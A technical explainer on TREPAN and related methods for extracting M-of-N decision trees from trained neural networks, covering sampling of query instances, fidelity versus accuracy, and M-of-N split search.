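# Extracting decision trees from neural networks with M-of-N splits: TREPAN and its successors

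## What it means to extract a decision tree from a trained network

TREPAN is an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison introduced it in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and Craven's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes it at greater length. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler model built to reproduce another model's answers. People mostly cannot read a network directly, so they read a small tree to learn what the network does.

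The network and the decision tree are both classifiers. Each takes an example, which is a list of feature values (such as a patient's age, sex and cholesterol level), and returns one of a few classes, such as "disease" or "okay".

### Decision trees and information gain

A decision tree classifies an example through a series of tests. Each internal node holds a split, which is a test on the example's features with one branch for each outcome, and each leaf holds a class. Craven illustrates this with a made-up tree for diagnosing heart disease. The root tests whether the patient's resting electrocardiogram is normal, abnormal or a sign of hypertrophy. One branch leads to a test of whether cholesterol is above 200, and another to a test of the patient's sex. The patient's record moves down the tree to a leaf, whose class is the diagnosis, and the tests along that one path explain why the tree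 gave it.

The standard algorithms for learning trees from data, C4.5 and CART, start with all the training examples at the root. They choose a split, divide the examples among its branches, and repeat the process on each part. C4.5 chooses by how much a split reduces uncertainty about the class. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a share $p_j$ of the examples in a set $S$ belongs to class $j$, then

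$$\text{info}(S) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j .$$

With two classes, entropy is 1 bit when the set contains equal numbers of each and 0 when every example belongs to the same class. A split $T$ that divides $S$ into parts $S_1, S_2, \dots$ has an information gain equal to the fall in entropy, where each part counts in proportion to its size:

$$\text{gain}(T) = \text{info}(S) - \sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|S|}\,\text{info}(S_i) .$$

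Suppose that four of eight patients have heart disease, so the entropy before any split is 1 bit. Five patients have cholesterol above 200, and four of those five have the disease. The other three are all healthy. The group of five has an entropy of 0.722 bits and the group of three has an entropy of 0, so the weighted average is 5/8 × 0.722 = 0.451 bits and the gain is 0.549 bits. Splitting by sex gives two groups of four, one with three sick patients and the other with one. Each group has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the gain is only 0.189 bits. The algorithm splits on cholesterol because that split has the higher gain.

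(By default C4.5 uses a slight variant of this measure, the gain ratio, but the idea is the same.)

### The task

Decision trees are easy to read, and one can be learned directly from the data. The reason to extract a tree from a trained network instead is that on some problems the network classifies new examples better. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and a neural network's bias suits some problems better than a tree learner's does.

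The drawback is that nobody can see what the network has learned. A network of the kind Craven studied consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below and passes it through a curve, usually one that squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units. A typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights, which is already a lot to read. The larger difficulty is that the effect of one feature may depend on the values of several others, and a concept that a doctor would recognise may exist only as a pattern across many hidden units, each of which also contributes to other patterns.

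Craven and Shavlik's task is to produce, from a trained network and its training data, a description that people can understand and that classifies examples as the network does. Researchers call this rule extraction, even when the description is a tree. Craven also requires that the method work on large networks with many inputs and need no special network architecture or training.

### Reading rules from the weights

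Most earlier methods derived rules from the network's individual units and weights. Craven's smallest example shows how this works and why it is attractive. A single output unit has five true-or-false inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit adds the weights of the true inputs, subtracts 9, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. If the first two inputs are true and the fifth is false, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because the third and fourth inputs cannot lower it, so the output is always "yes". The output is also "yes" if the first three inputs are true, or if the first and third are true and the fifth is false. Together, these three rules describe the unit exactly.

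For a network with hidden layers, a method of this kind extracts rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them. Working on one unit at a time makes the search much smaller. With $n$ true-or-false features, there are $3^n$ possible rules that join features with "and", since each feature can appear as it is, appear negated, or be left out. But the sign of a feature's weight shows which of the two forms can help activate the unit, which leaves $2^n$ rules. For 20 features, the count drops from about 3.5 billion to about a million.

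One of Craven's objections is that many of these methods work only if the network was trained in a special way, for instance with a penalty that pushes every weight towards one of a few fixed values. Craven's own earlier method has this limitation too. A network trained in this way has a different inductive bias from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network predicted best, a readable account of the specially trained network does not explain the better predictor.

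The methods also assume that each unit is either on or off, like the unit in the example. Hidden units in real networks often take intermediate values. So do output units when there are more than two classes, because the network's prediction is usually the class whose unit is most active, and that unit may be far from fully on.

Writing rules for every hidden unit also makes the rule set longer for a bigger network, even if that network computes nothing more complicated. Because networks tend to spread one useful concept over many hidden units, the rules for any single unit may mean little to an expert in the field.

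Other methods skipped the hidden units and looked for rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. The most general was Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis, which tests a candidate rule by working out the range of activations each unit could have if the rule's conditions held. It doesn't require the network to be trained in a special way. However, it treats the hidden units in a layer as if they varied independently, so it fails to confirm some valid rules and often produces rules that are too narrow. It also lacked an efficient way to search for candidate rules. Craven notes that the most widely applicable methods generally scaled worst to large problems.

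*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) uses the field's later names for the two kinds of method, decompositional and pedagogical. Decompositional methods extract rules unit by unit, while pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and relate its inputs to its outputs. Zhou classifies both Thrun's method and TREPAN as pedagogical, which is a little awkward because Thrun's method, unlike TREPAN, requires the network's weights.

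### The network as an oracle

TREPAN treats extraction as a learning problem. The function to be learned is the one the trained network computes, and the result is a decision tree. A learning algorithm needs labelled examples, and the network can label any input in a single run. TREPAN uses the network only as an oracle, which returns a class for any input it is given.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined several kinds of query that a learner can put to an oracle. She illustrated them with poker, where the concept to learn is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. In a membership query, the learner submits one pair of hands, and the oracle says whether the first beats the second. In a subset query, the learner submits a set of pairs, and the oracle answers yes only if the first hand wins in every pair.

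Two years before TREPAN, *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) also treated extraction as learning, but its method produced rules and relied on subset queries. A subset query tests whether all the inputs that meet a rule's conditions get the class it predicts. The arithmetic above can answer this for a single unit, but a network with hidden layers requires something like Thrun's method, with the weakness already described. TREPAN makes only membership queries, which are simpler, take less computation, and can be answered by almost any classifier. Craven and Shavlik point out that the network could be replaced by a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example by looking up similar stored ones, or by an ensemble, a group of models that vote.

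The second benefit is that TREPAN has more examples to use deep in the tree. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples as it goes deeper because every split divides what is left. One data set in the 1996 paper has records of 303 heart patients. After four levels of even two-way splits, each of the 16 nodes holds about 19 records, so a few unusual patients can decide the test or class chosen there. TREPAN sets a minimum sample for every node, which was 1,000 in that paper's experiments. If 19 real examples reach a node, TREPAN generates 981 artificial inputs, called query instances, that would also reach that node and has the network label them.

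One could go further and have the network label every possible input, then train C4.5 on the results. Craven accepts that this might work when there are few possible inputs, but it is infeasible for most real problems. Another data set in the paper consists of DNA sequences with 57 positions, each holding one of four bases, which gives about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs. If even one feature is real-valued, the number of possible inputs is infinite.

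TREPAN uses the network as an oracle and treats its class as correct, even for training examples whose true class is known, so the tree inherits the network's mistakes. The network will also label combinations of feature values that no patient could have. And the method ignores what the network computes between input and output. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) survey work that combines networks with trees and name TREPAN as the first method of its kind to use a decision tree. But they regard the loss of the intermediate layers as a serious limit, and they rate decompositional methods higher at preserving structure and fidelity. Inputs and outputs are enough for studying which patients the network will classify as sick, but a tree fitted to them is weak evidence of how the network arrives at that answer internally.

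### Fidelity and accuracy

There are two different ways to score an extracted tree. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same class. Accuracy is the share on which the tree gives the true class. If $x$ is an input drawn from some stated distribution, then

$$\text{fidelity} = P\big(\text{tree}(x) = \text{network}(x)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = P\big(\text{tree}(x) = \text{truth}(x)\big).$$

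Four invented patients are enough to separate them.

| Patient | True class | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | disease | disease |
| 2 | okay | okay | okay |
| 3 | disease | okay | disease |
| 4 | okay | disease | disease |

The tree agrees with the network on patients 1, 2 and 4, so its fidelity is 75%. It is right about patients 1, 2 and 3, so its accuracy is also 75%. The network is right about only two of the four. Changing the tree to copy the network's mistake on patient 3 would raise its fidelity to 100% but lower its accuracy to 50%, the same as the network's. Correcting the original tree on patient 4 instead would raise its accuracy to 100% but lower its fidelity to 50%.

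Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argues that researchers had mixed up two goals. Someone who uses the network only to get an accurate, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. A tree that improves on the network is worse for the second purpose because it hides errors that the person needs to know about. Craven and Shavlik report both fidelity and accuracy because they wanted to explain the network and also to show that their trees could beat trees learned directly from the data.

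The more often the tree and the network agree, the less their accuracies can differ. If they agree on 95% of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most 5 percentage points, because they are either both right or both wrong on those inputs. A faithful copy of an accurate network is therefore accurate too. But similar accuracy doesn't imply agreement, since two models can each be right for 75% of patients and be wrong about different ones.

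Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A tree may agree with the network on nearly all of a hospital's patients but on a much smaller share of inputs with random feature values. Craven measures fidelity on real examples held out from the extraction, so the result reflects the inputs seen in practice.

### Why a tree, and how TREPAN builds it

Craven attributes some of the 1994 precursor's problems to its producing rules rather than a tree. A set of rules covers only the inputs that satisfy at least one rule, and as an algorithm adds rules, the remaining uncovered inputs become harder to find. A tree covers every possible input from the start, even when it is a single node that assigns everything to the same class. This makes the algorithm's task easier, since it only has to find a leaf where the tree matches the network poorly and split it. Each split makes the tree larger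 and may make it more faithful, and the user can stop when the tree is as large as they are willing to read. Each path from the root to a leaf can also be written as a rule. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) describes the whole procedure as gradually refining a model of the entire network.

The conference paper and the thesis differ in some details. In the thesis version TREPAN works like this:

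1. Run every training example through the network and replace its recorded class with the class the network returns.
2. Estimate how the feature values are distributed in the training data. This estimate is the instance model. Draw query instances from it until the root has its minimum sample, have the network label them, and make the root a leaf with the most common class.
3. From the leaves still waiting for expansion, take the one where a split could add most to the tree's fidelity. This is the leaf with the largest share of all inputs on which tree and network disagree.
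4. Find the single yes-or-no condition (a literal, such as "age above 60") with the highest information gain at that leaf, then try to improve it by adding more literals to make an M-of-N test, which is satisfied when at least M of its N literals are true.
5. Turn the leaf into an internal node with this test, create a child for each outcome, and pass each training example down to the child it belongs to.
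6. Top up each child to the minimum sample with query instances that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root. Have the network label them, and give the child its most common class.
7. If it is nearly certain that the network gives one class to everything that reaches the child, leave it as a leaf. Otherwise add it to the leaves waiting for expansion.
8. Go back to step 3 until no leaves are waiting or the tree has reached the size limit the user set. Then merge any branches whose leaves all give the same class, which shortens the tree without changing any of its answers.

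## Choosing the inputs on which to question the network

TREPAN can have the network label any input, so the user has to choose which inputs it labels. A tree small enough to read usually cannot match the network everywhere. It tends to match best where the sample has the most inputs, so the same network can yield a different tree when the inputs are drawn from a different distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining an explanation as a simpler model of a system, scored by its expected error over a stated distribution of questions.

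### Four sources of inputs

The easiest source of inputs is the training data, with the network's answers replacing the recorded classes. Every input is real, and no model of the inputs is needed. The approach is still common. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods for explaining random forests, which are large ensembles of decision trees. Six of them fit a simple model to the forest's predictions on existing data, a technique called oracle coaching in the paper. The main weakness of this approach is that few examples reach the nodes deep in the tree. Another, described in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Fusi and Mackey, 2018), is that a model is often overconfident on its training examples, so its answers there are a poor guide to its answers on new inputs.

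Real examples without known classes avoid that problem. Craven gives the example of molecular biology, where there are plenty of DNA sequences that nobody has characterised. They can't be used to train a classifier, but the network can label them. A robot can likewise record its sensor readings all day. For a network that controlled elevators in a simulated building, Craven ran the simulator for 30 simulated hours and saved 16,623 situations along with the network's decisions. Liu and colleagues also regard fresh unlabelled data as ideal, but often none is left once the original model has been trained. Even when the collection is large, each node receives fewer examples as the tree divides them.

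A third option is to sample uniformly, so that every allowed value of a feature is equally likely. Craven considers this reasonable if the aim is equally high fidelity across the whole input space. The price is that a combination of symptoms no doctor has ever seen counts as much as a common one. (If the model to be explained is itself an ensemble of trees, there is a way to get perfect fidelity everywhere without sampling. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that compiles the ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical answers, though that tree may still be too large to read.)

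By default, TREPAN draws new inputs from the instance model, its estimate of how the training data is distributed. It can draw as many as it needs, and most fall where real data is likely to fall.

Liu and colleagues measured what artificial inputs can add, using a more powerful generator than TREPAN's. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. A forest of 500 trees labelled the artificial examples, and they fitted a single tree to the forest's outputs. One task was to predict whether a web page would stay of interest. They scored models by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A tree learned directly from the true classes scored 0.731. Fitting the tree to the forest's outputs instead raised the score to 0.856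 with the training data and 0.882 with artificial pages, close to the forest's own 0.889. These scores are measured against the true classes, so they measure fidelity to the forest only indirectly.

Liu and colleagues found that adding the same kind of artificial data to an ordinary learner's training set lowered its accuracy. The class assigned to an artificial example may be wrong in ordinary learning, but not in extraction, where the correct label is whatever the model returns.

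### TREPAN's instance model

TREPAN models each feature separately. For a discrete feature it counts frequencies: if 200 of 300 patients are men, each artificial patient is a man with probability 2/3. For a continuous feature it uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each of the $m$ values in the training data and averages them:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

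Here $\mu_j$ is the feature's value in the $j$th example. A sample from this estimate is a training value picked at random plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. $\sigma$ is about 0.06 with 300 examples and about 0.23 with 19, so the estimate is smoother when there is less data. The formula for $\sigma$ does not account for the feature's units, so it makes sense only if the features are on similar scales.

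A feature's marginal distribution is its distribution regardless of the other features. Drawing every feature from its own marginal treats the features as independent, which they rarely are. If two yes-or-no features always have the same value in real data, and each is "yes" half the time, they will differ in half of the artificial inputs. With five such pairs, only one artificial input in 32 is a combination that could occur in real data.

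Craven partly remedies this by estimating the marginals again at nodes further down the tree, a step the conference paper does not mention. Once the tree has split on one feature of a linked pair, every real example in the "yes" branch also has "yes" for the other feature, so an estimate from those examples gets the pair right.

Fewer training examples reach the lower nodes, so a model estimated there can be worse than one from higher in the tree. TREPAN therefore makes a new model only if the examples at a node differ clearly from those at the nearest ancestor that has its own model. It checks one feature at a time. For discrete features it uses a chi-square test, which compares the number of examples in each category with the number expected if the distribution had not changed. For continuous features it uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative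 distributions. It leaves out features that the splits above have already constrained.

If any feature differs significantly, the node gets its own model; otherwise it uses the ancestor's. Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, so TREPAN applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Craven set the overall level at 0.10, so with ten features, each test uses a level of 0.01.

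### How many inputs to draw

When too few training examples reach a node, a routine called DrawSample adds query instances until the sample reaches the minimum size. Craven and Shavlik had set that minimum at 1,000, and Craven's thesis raised it to 10,000.

If the network gives one class to about half of the inputs at a node, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 19 examples, 1.6 points with 1,000, and 0.5 points with 10,000. Drawing more inputs reduces this sampling error but does not correct an instance model that is wrong.

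In Craven's worst-case analysis, the time needed to draw a node's sample grows with the square of the sample size, partly because each restriction on a continuous feature requires updating an estimate built from many values. The time needed to search for an M-of-N test grows just as fast with the sample size and faster with the number of features, so the search usually takes longer than the sampling. For a network that predicted exchange rates, Craven tried minimum sample sizes of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, along with different settings for the split search, and kept the tree that agreed best with the network on a separate validation set. TREPAC, from *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), instead calculates the sample size from the statistical guarantee the user wants.

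### Drawing an input that reaches a given node

A query instance for a node has to pass every test on the path from the root. Tests on a single feature are simple to satisfy: if the path requires age above 60, TREPAN cuts the age distribution off at 60 and draws from what remains. An M-of-N test is harder because there are many ways to satisfy it. The routine that handles this is DrawInstance:

1. Restrict each feature's distribution according to the single-feature tests on the path.
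2. For each M-of-N test on the path, work out how likely each literal is to be true under the current distributions. Pick one literal at random, with odds in proportion to these probabilities, and make it a further restriction. Repeat until the test is certain to pass.
3. Draw a value for each feature from its restricted distribution.

An M-of-N test fails when at least N − M + 1 of its literals are false, so on the failing branch the routine picks literals to make false.

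Craven works through an example in which the feature $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the feature $x_2$ is true or false with equal probability. To reach the node, an input must have $x_1$ above 0.4 and then satisfy 1-of-{$x_1$ below 0.6, $x_2$ true}.

The first condition leaves $x_1$ uniform between 0.4 and 1. A third of that range lies below 0.6, so the literal on $x_1$ has probability 1/3, while the literal on $x_2$ has probability 1/2. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives selection probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5. If the routine picks the literal on $x_2$, it fixes $x_2$ as true, which satisfies the test, and draws $x_1$ from between 0.4 and 1. In Craven's run, $x_1$ is 0.65.

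TREPAN forbids the same feature from appearing in more than one M-of-N test on a path because DrawInstance never backtracks. Without the rule, an early choice could lead to a dead end. For example, a path might have three tests on true-or-false features: 1-of-{$x_1$ true, $x_2$ true}, 1-of-{$x_1$ false, $x_3$ true} and 1-of-{$x_1$ false, $x_3$ false}. If DrawInstance satisfies the first test by making $x_1$ true, the other two require $x_3$ to be both true and false. It would have to go back and make $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true. Finding values that satisfy every test on such a path is, in general, the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

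Under the rule, no two M-of-N tests on a path share a feature, so satisfying one cannot violate another. Single-feature tests can still reuse a feature, as $x_1$ shows, because the routine applies them first and then never selects a literal that contradicts them. Craven adds that the rule makes trees easier to read, since the reader doesn't have to work out how several M-of-N tests on the same feature interact.

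### A bias in DrawInstance

Craven states that DrawInstance draws from the joint distribution of the features given the constraints. The thesis gives no proof, and working through its example by hand produces a different answer.

If $x_1$ is uniform between 0.4 and 1, both literals in the 1-of-2 test are true with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and at least one is true with probability 1/3 + 1/2 − 1/6 = 2/3. Among inputs that pass the test, the share with both true should therefore be 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 0.25. DrawInstance can produce an input with both true in two ways. It can pick the literal on $x_1$ (probability 2/5) and then draw $x_2$ as true (1/2), or pick the literal on $x_2$ (3/5) and then draw $x_1$ below 0.6 (1/3). The share of its inputs with both true is therefore 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.40.

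| Literals that are true | Exact probability | DrawInstance |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| only "$x_1$ below 0.6" | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| only "$x_2$ true" | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In any 1-of-N test, the routine counts an input once for every literal it satisfies, so an input that satisfies three literals gets three times the weight it should have relative to an input that satisfies one. The sample therefore over-represents inputs that satisfy several literals. This can affect the class a node gets and the splits chosen below it. How much harm this does in practice is unclear, but Craven measured fidelity on real held-out examples, so the published figures already include any harm.

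Rejection sampling draws inputs without regard to the M-of-N test and discards those that fail it, which gives the exact distribution. In the example, two draws in three pass, so little extra sampling is needed. But fewer inputs pass as the tests along a path accumulate. If one input in 1,000 passes all the tests, 10,000 query instances take about ten million draws. The network does not have to label the discarded inputs, which helps if it is slow.

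In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) compared their own extraction algorithm, which samples directly at each node, with an older method, born-again trees, which uses rejection sampling. The older method could not generate many new points at the deeper levels. They also extracted ten trees with each method from a forest that predicts diabetes risk and checked how often two trees had the same split at the same place. With a sample-size setting of 2,000, the splits matched 52% of the time for direct sampling and 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000, the figures were 67% and 25%.

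There is also a fast exact method if the instance model treats features as independent, as TREPAN's does, and each literal concerns a different feature. One decides the literals in turn. If $p_1$ is the probability of the first literal, its probability given that the test passes is

$$p_1 \times \frac{P(\text{at least } M-1 \text{ of the other literals are true})}{P(\text{at least } M \text{ of all } N \text{ are true})} .$$

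In the example this is 1/3 × 1 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2. If $x_1$ is below 0.6, $x_2$ can be either true or false; otherwise $x_2$ must be true. This gives exactly the probabilities in the middle column of the table. The calculation requires only a running count of the literals that are true so far, so it takes little computation even for long tests.

### What happens without each part

Craven tested the value of the sampling method with lesion experiments, in each of which he removed one component and measured what changed. He used six data sets, including heart disease records and telephone line faults. He grew each tree to 31 internal nodes and measured its fidelity on held-out examples after every new node.

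Removing the re-estimation at lower nodes made almost no difference on any data set. Either the local models were no better than the global one, or a better model of this kind did not improve the tree. Craven kept the local models because they took little computation and never made the results worse. The other two changes had larger effects.

| Data set | Uniform sampling instead of an instance model | Training data only, no query instances |
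|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | much worse | worse |
| Stress in English words (NETtalk) | much worse | worse |
| DNA promoters | no large loss | worse |
| Protein-coding DNA | no large loss | about the same |
| Congressional votes | no large loss | about the same |
| Telephone faults | much worse | better |

Uniform sampling did the most damage on the telephone data, where TREPAN used its splits on regions of the input space that contain hardly any real cases. It probably did little harm on the promoter data because the four DNA bases are about equally common, so uniform sampling is already close to the marginal distributions. A small experiment in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) also favours realistic inputs. It used a random forest on two-dimensional data and surrogates that each imitated the forest near one point. As the sampling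 moved gradually from uniform towards the distribution of the data, the surrogates became more like ones fitted to real data.

Without query instances, the trees for heart disease and promoters ran out of examples before they reached 31 nodes, and their fidelity often fell as they grew. The protein-coding data has 20,000 examples, which probably explains why query instances added little there.

On the telephone data, by contrast, using only the training data raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in this data set depend on one another in many known ways, and Craven's explanation is that the instance model ignored these dependencies and produced misleading samples. The results fit this explanation, since real examples did best, inputs with realistic single features came next, and uniform inputs did worst. But Craven did not test it directly by rerunning the experiment with a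 model that captured the dependencies.

### Spotting dependent features and sampling them properly

This failure is easy to overlook, because a tree can agree with the network on nearly all the query instances and still disagree with it on many real inputs. The most direct check is to repeat the comparison that exposed the failure, by extracting one tree with query instances and another from the training data alone, then measuring the fidelity of both on real examples that neither has used. If the tree extracted without query instances has higher fidelity, the instance model is the first thing to suspect.

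One can also test the instance model before growing any tree. *Adversarial Random Forests for Density Estimation and Generative Modeling* (Watson, Kapar and colleagues, 2022) builds on an older method that creates artificial rows by drawing each feature from its marginal, then trains a random forest to tell them from real rows. If the features are independent, the forest can do no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy when there are as many artificial rows as real ones. Higher accuracy on held-out rows means that the features depend on one another.

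A simpler check is to compare correlations. *TabTreeFormer* (2025), which introduces a generator for tabular data, reports a "Shape" measure that compares the distribution of each column in the real and artificial data, and a "Trend" measure that compares the correlations between pairs of columns. An instance model like TREPAN's should do well on Shape, but it will do badly on Trend if pairs of features are linked. Pairwise correlations can miss dependencies among three or more features, which the forest may still pick up.

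Neither check shows whether the dependencies matter for extraction. Neighbouring letters in English words depend strongly on each other, yet query instances improved the NETtalk trees. The direct comparison of fidelity is therefore still worth running before giving up on queries.

If the instance model is at fault, the options are to restrict the sampling or replace the model. For the related task of generating test inputs for a classifier, *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) combines the conditions along the paths of a TREPAN tree with constraints inferred from the training data. Rules of this kind could also keep impossible combinations out of TREPAN's own samples. (Grouping related features in the splits is a separate remedy, and a later section covers it.)

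Craven suggested replacing the marginals with a Bayesian network, a model that records which features depend on which. TREPAN would then need an inference algorithm to sample from the Bayesian network under the conditions of a path. *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (2026) reports that recent generators, including diffusion models, produce much more realistic tabular data. But Watson and colleagues point out that deep generative models generally offer no practical way to fix some conditions and sample the rest. If a generator only produces whole examples, TREPAN has to use rejection sampling, which is slowest at the deep nodes, where real examples are scarcest.

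Bastani and colleagues avoid this with a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as several overlapping clusters. Features are independent within a cluster but can be correlated overall because the clusters have different centres. A path of single-feature tests cuts out a box in the input space. Their algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies inside the box, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount times the cluster's weight, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve inside the box. The samples follow the mixture within the box exactly, and no draws are discarded. The resulting trees agreed with the model being explained better than CART's trees did in all 12 combinations of data set and model, although some differences were small. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Gaussian mixture, because CART used no query instances at all.

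The adversarial random forests of Watson and colleagues use the same test to detect dependence between features and to define regions. A forest learns to distinguish real rows from artificial ones, and its leaves divide the input space into boxes. The algorithm then draws new artificial rows by choosing a leaf and sampling each feature independently from the real values inside it, and trains a new forest to distinguish these from real rows. It repeats these steps until the forest can no longer distinguish the two, at which point the features are roughly independent within each leaf. The method handles both discrete and continuous features. In Watson and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as deep generators or better, and ran about 100 times faster on average. Strong or complicated dependencies can still require deep trees or many rounds.

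Both models could also supply query instances for M-of-N trees. Within one cluster or leaf the features are independent, so the exact counting method above gives the probability that an input from it passes each M-of-N test on the path. No two of those tests share a feature, so multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the input passes the whole path. TREPAN could then choose a cluster or leaf in proportion to its weight times this chance, and draw an input from it that passes the path, without rejecting any.

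## Why a split counts conditions, and how to find a good one

Once a node has its labelled sample, TREPAN chooses a test to divide it. C4.5 and CART test one feature at a time, while TREPAN can also test whether at least M of N literals are true. For example, the test 2-of-{age above 60, cholesterol above 200, abnormal electrocardiogram} sends a patient down the "yes" branch if at least two of the three literals are true. An N-of-N test is the same as joining the literals with "and", and a 1-of-N test is the same as joining them with "or".

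### Threshold units count too

Suppose a threshold unit has N inputs, all with the same positive weight $w$, and outputs "yes" when the weights of its true inputs total more than $t$. The total depends only on how many inputs are true, so the unit computes an M-of-N test, where M is the smallest whole number above $t/w$. With weights of 4 and a threshold of 9, M is 3.

A negative weight works the same way after a small change. Adding −4 when an input is true is equivalent to adding 4 when it is false and raising the threshold by 4. The small unit from the first section had weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9. This is equivalent to a unit with weights of 6, 4, 4 and 4 on the literals $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and "not $x_5$", and a threshold of 13. The last three weights add up to only 12, so $x_1$ must be true, and any two of the others are then enough. The three rules that described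 this unit reduce to "$x_1$ and 2-of-{$x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_5$}", which fits in a tree with two internal nodes.

A unit with unequal positive weights still computes an M-of-N test as long as the M smallest weights add up to more than the threshold and the M − 1 largest do not. It can also have weak inputs that never change the result. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) gives the example of a unit with three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1. The four weak inputs add at most 4.4. With one strong input true, the total is at most 10.5, and with two it is at least 12.2, so for any threshold between those values the unit computes 2-of-3 on the strong inputs.

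This is a reason to expect M-of-N tests to suit networks, but not a guarantee. A network with hidden layers combines many units, most of them with unequal weights, and TREPAN does not use the weights. It assumes that counting satisfied conditions describes the function from inputs to classes well.

### What one count replaces

Without counting, an M-of-N test needs one "and" rule for every way of choosing M literals from N, which is $\binom{N}{M}$ rules. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs even more internal nodes than that. Suppose each literal concerns a different feature. After the tree tests one literal, the "yes" branch still has to check for M − 1 of the remaining N − 1 literals, and the "no" branch for M of the remaining N − 1. If $L(M,N)$ is the number of leaves, then

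$$L(M,N) = L(M-1,\,N-1) + L(M,\,N-1),$$

and a branch ends in a single leaf when M reaches 0 or exceeds the number of literals left. The solution is $\binom{N+1}{M}$ leaves, and a tree of two-way splits has one internal node fewer than it has leaves:

$$\text{internal nodes} = \binom{N+1}{M} - 1 .$$

| Test | "And" rules | Internal nodes with single-feature splits |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 5 |
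| 3-of-5 | 10 | 19 |
| 5-of-10 | 252 | 461 |

Testing the features in a different order doesn't make the tree smaller, because the literals are interchangeable. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 internal nodes in the conference paper, which is too few for single-feature splits to represent even one 3-of-5 test exactly.

The tree is so large because it repeats tests. To compute 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$}, it tests $x_1$ at the root and then must test $x_2$ and $x_3$ in both branches. In *Learning DNF by Decision Trees* (1989), Pagallo calls this the replication problem. It affects many concepts made of several "and" rules joined by "or". Pagallo's remedy was to let the learner build more complex features to use as tests. An M-of-N test is one kind of complex feature.

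### Earlier uses of M-of-N

*Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms* (Murphy and Pazzani, 1991) introduced the idea of splitting on M-of-N tests. Its algorithm, ID2-of-3, extends ID3, the predecessor of C4.5, and learns from data without a network. A summary slide, *ID-2-of-3 (Murphy & Pazzani, 1991)*, gives the example 2-of-3(age below 15, normal tears, astigmatic). The algorithm starts with the best single literal and adds others greedily, as TREPAN's search does.

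On ordinary data, the benefit of M-of-N splits varies. A companion slide, *ID2-of-3 Results*, compares the two algorithms on 13 data sets, each randomly divided into training and test examples 50 times. ID2-of-3 was more accurate on 12 of them. The gain was largest on tic-tac-toe positions (85.5% to 94.6%) and under one percentage point on several other data sets. Craven and Shavlik compared ID2-of-3 with C4.5, pruning both kinds of tree. ID2-of-3 was more accurate on heart disease and protein-coding DNA, but less accurate on promoters and congressional votes. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than ID2-of-3's on all four. Both TREPAN and ID2-of-3 use M-of-N splits, so much of TREPAN's advantage must come from the network's labels and the extra query instances.

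Towell and Shavlik arrived at M-of-N by reading a network's weights. They worked with knowledge-based networks, which are built from expert-written rules and then trained on examples. They first extracted "and" rules from each unit with a method called SUBSET, and noticed that these rules often contained an implicit M-of-N concept. In one example, SUBSET produces four rules that amount to 3-of-{B, C, D, not E}.

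Towell and Shavlik's algorithm, MofN, looks for such groups directly:

1. Group the weights entering each unit into clusters, merging the closest pair until no two clusters are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its cluster.
3. Drop clusters that cannot change the unit's output, or that never change it on a training example.
4. Retrain the thresholds, keeping the weights fixed.
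5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count with a threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite the rule as M-of-N tests.

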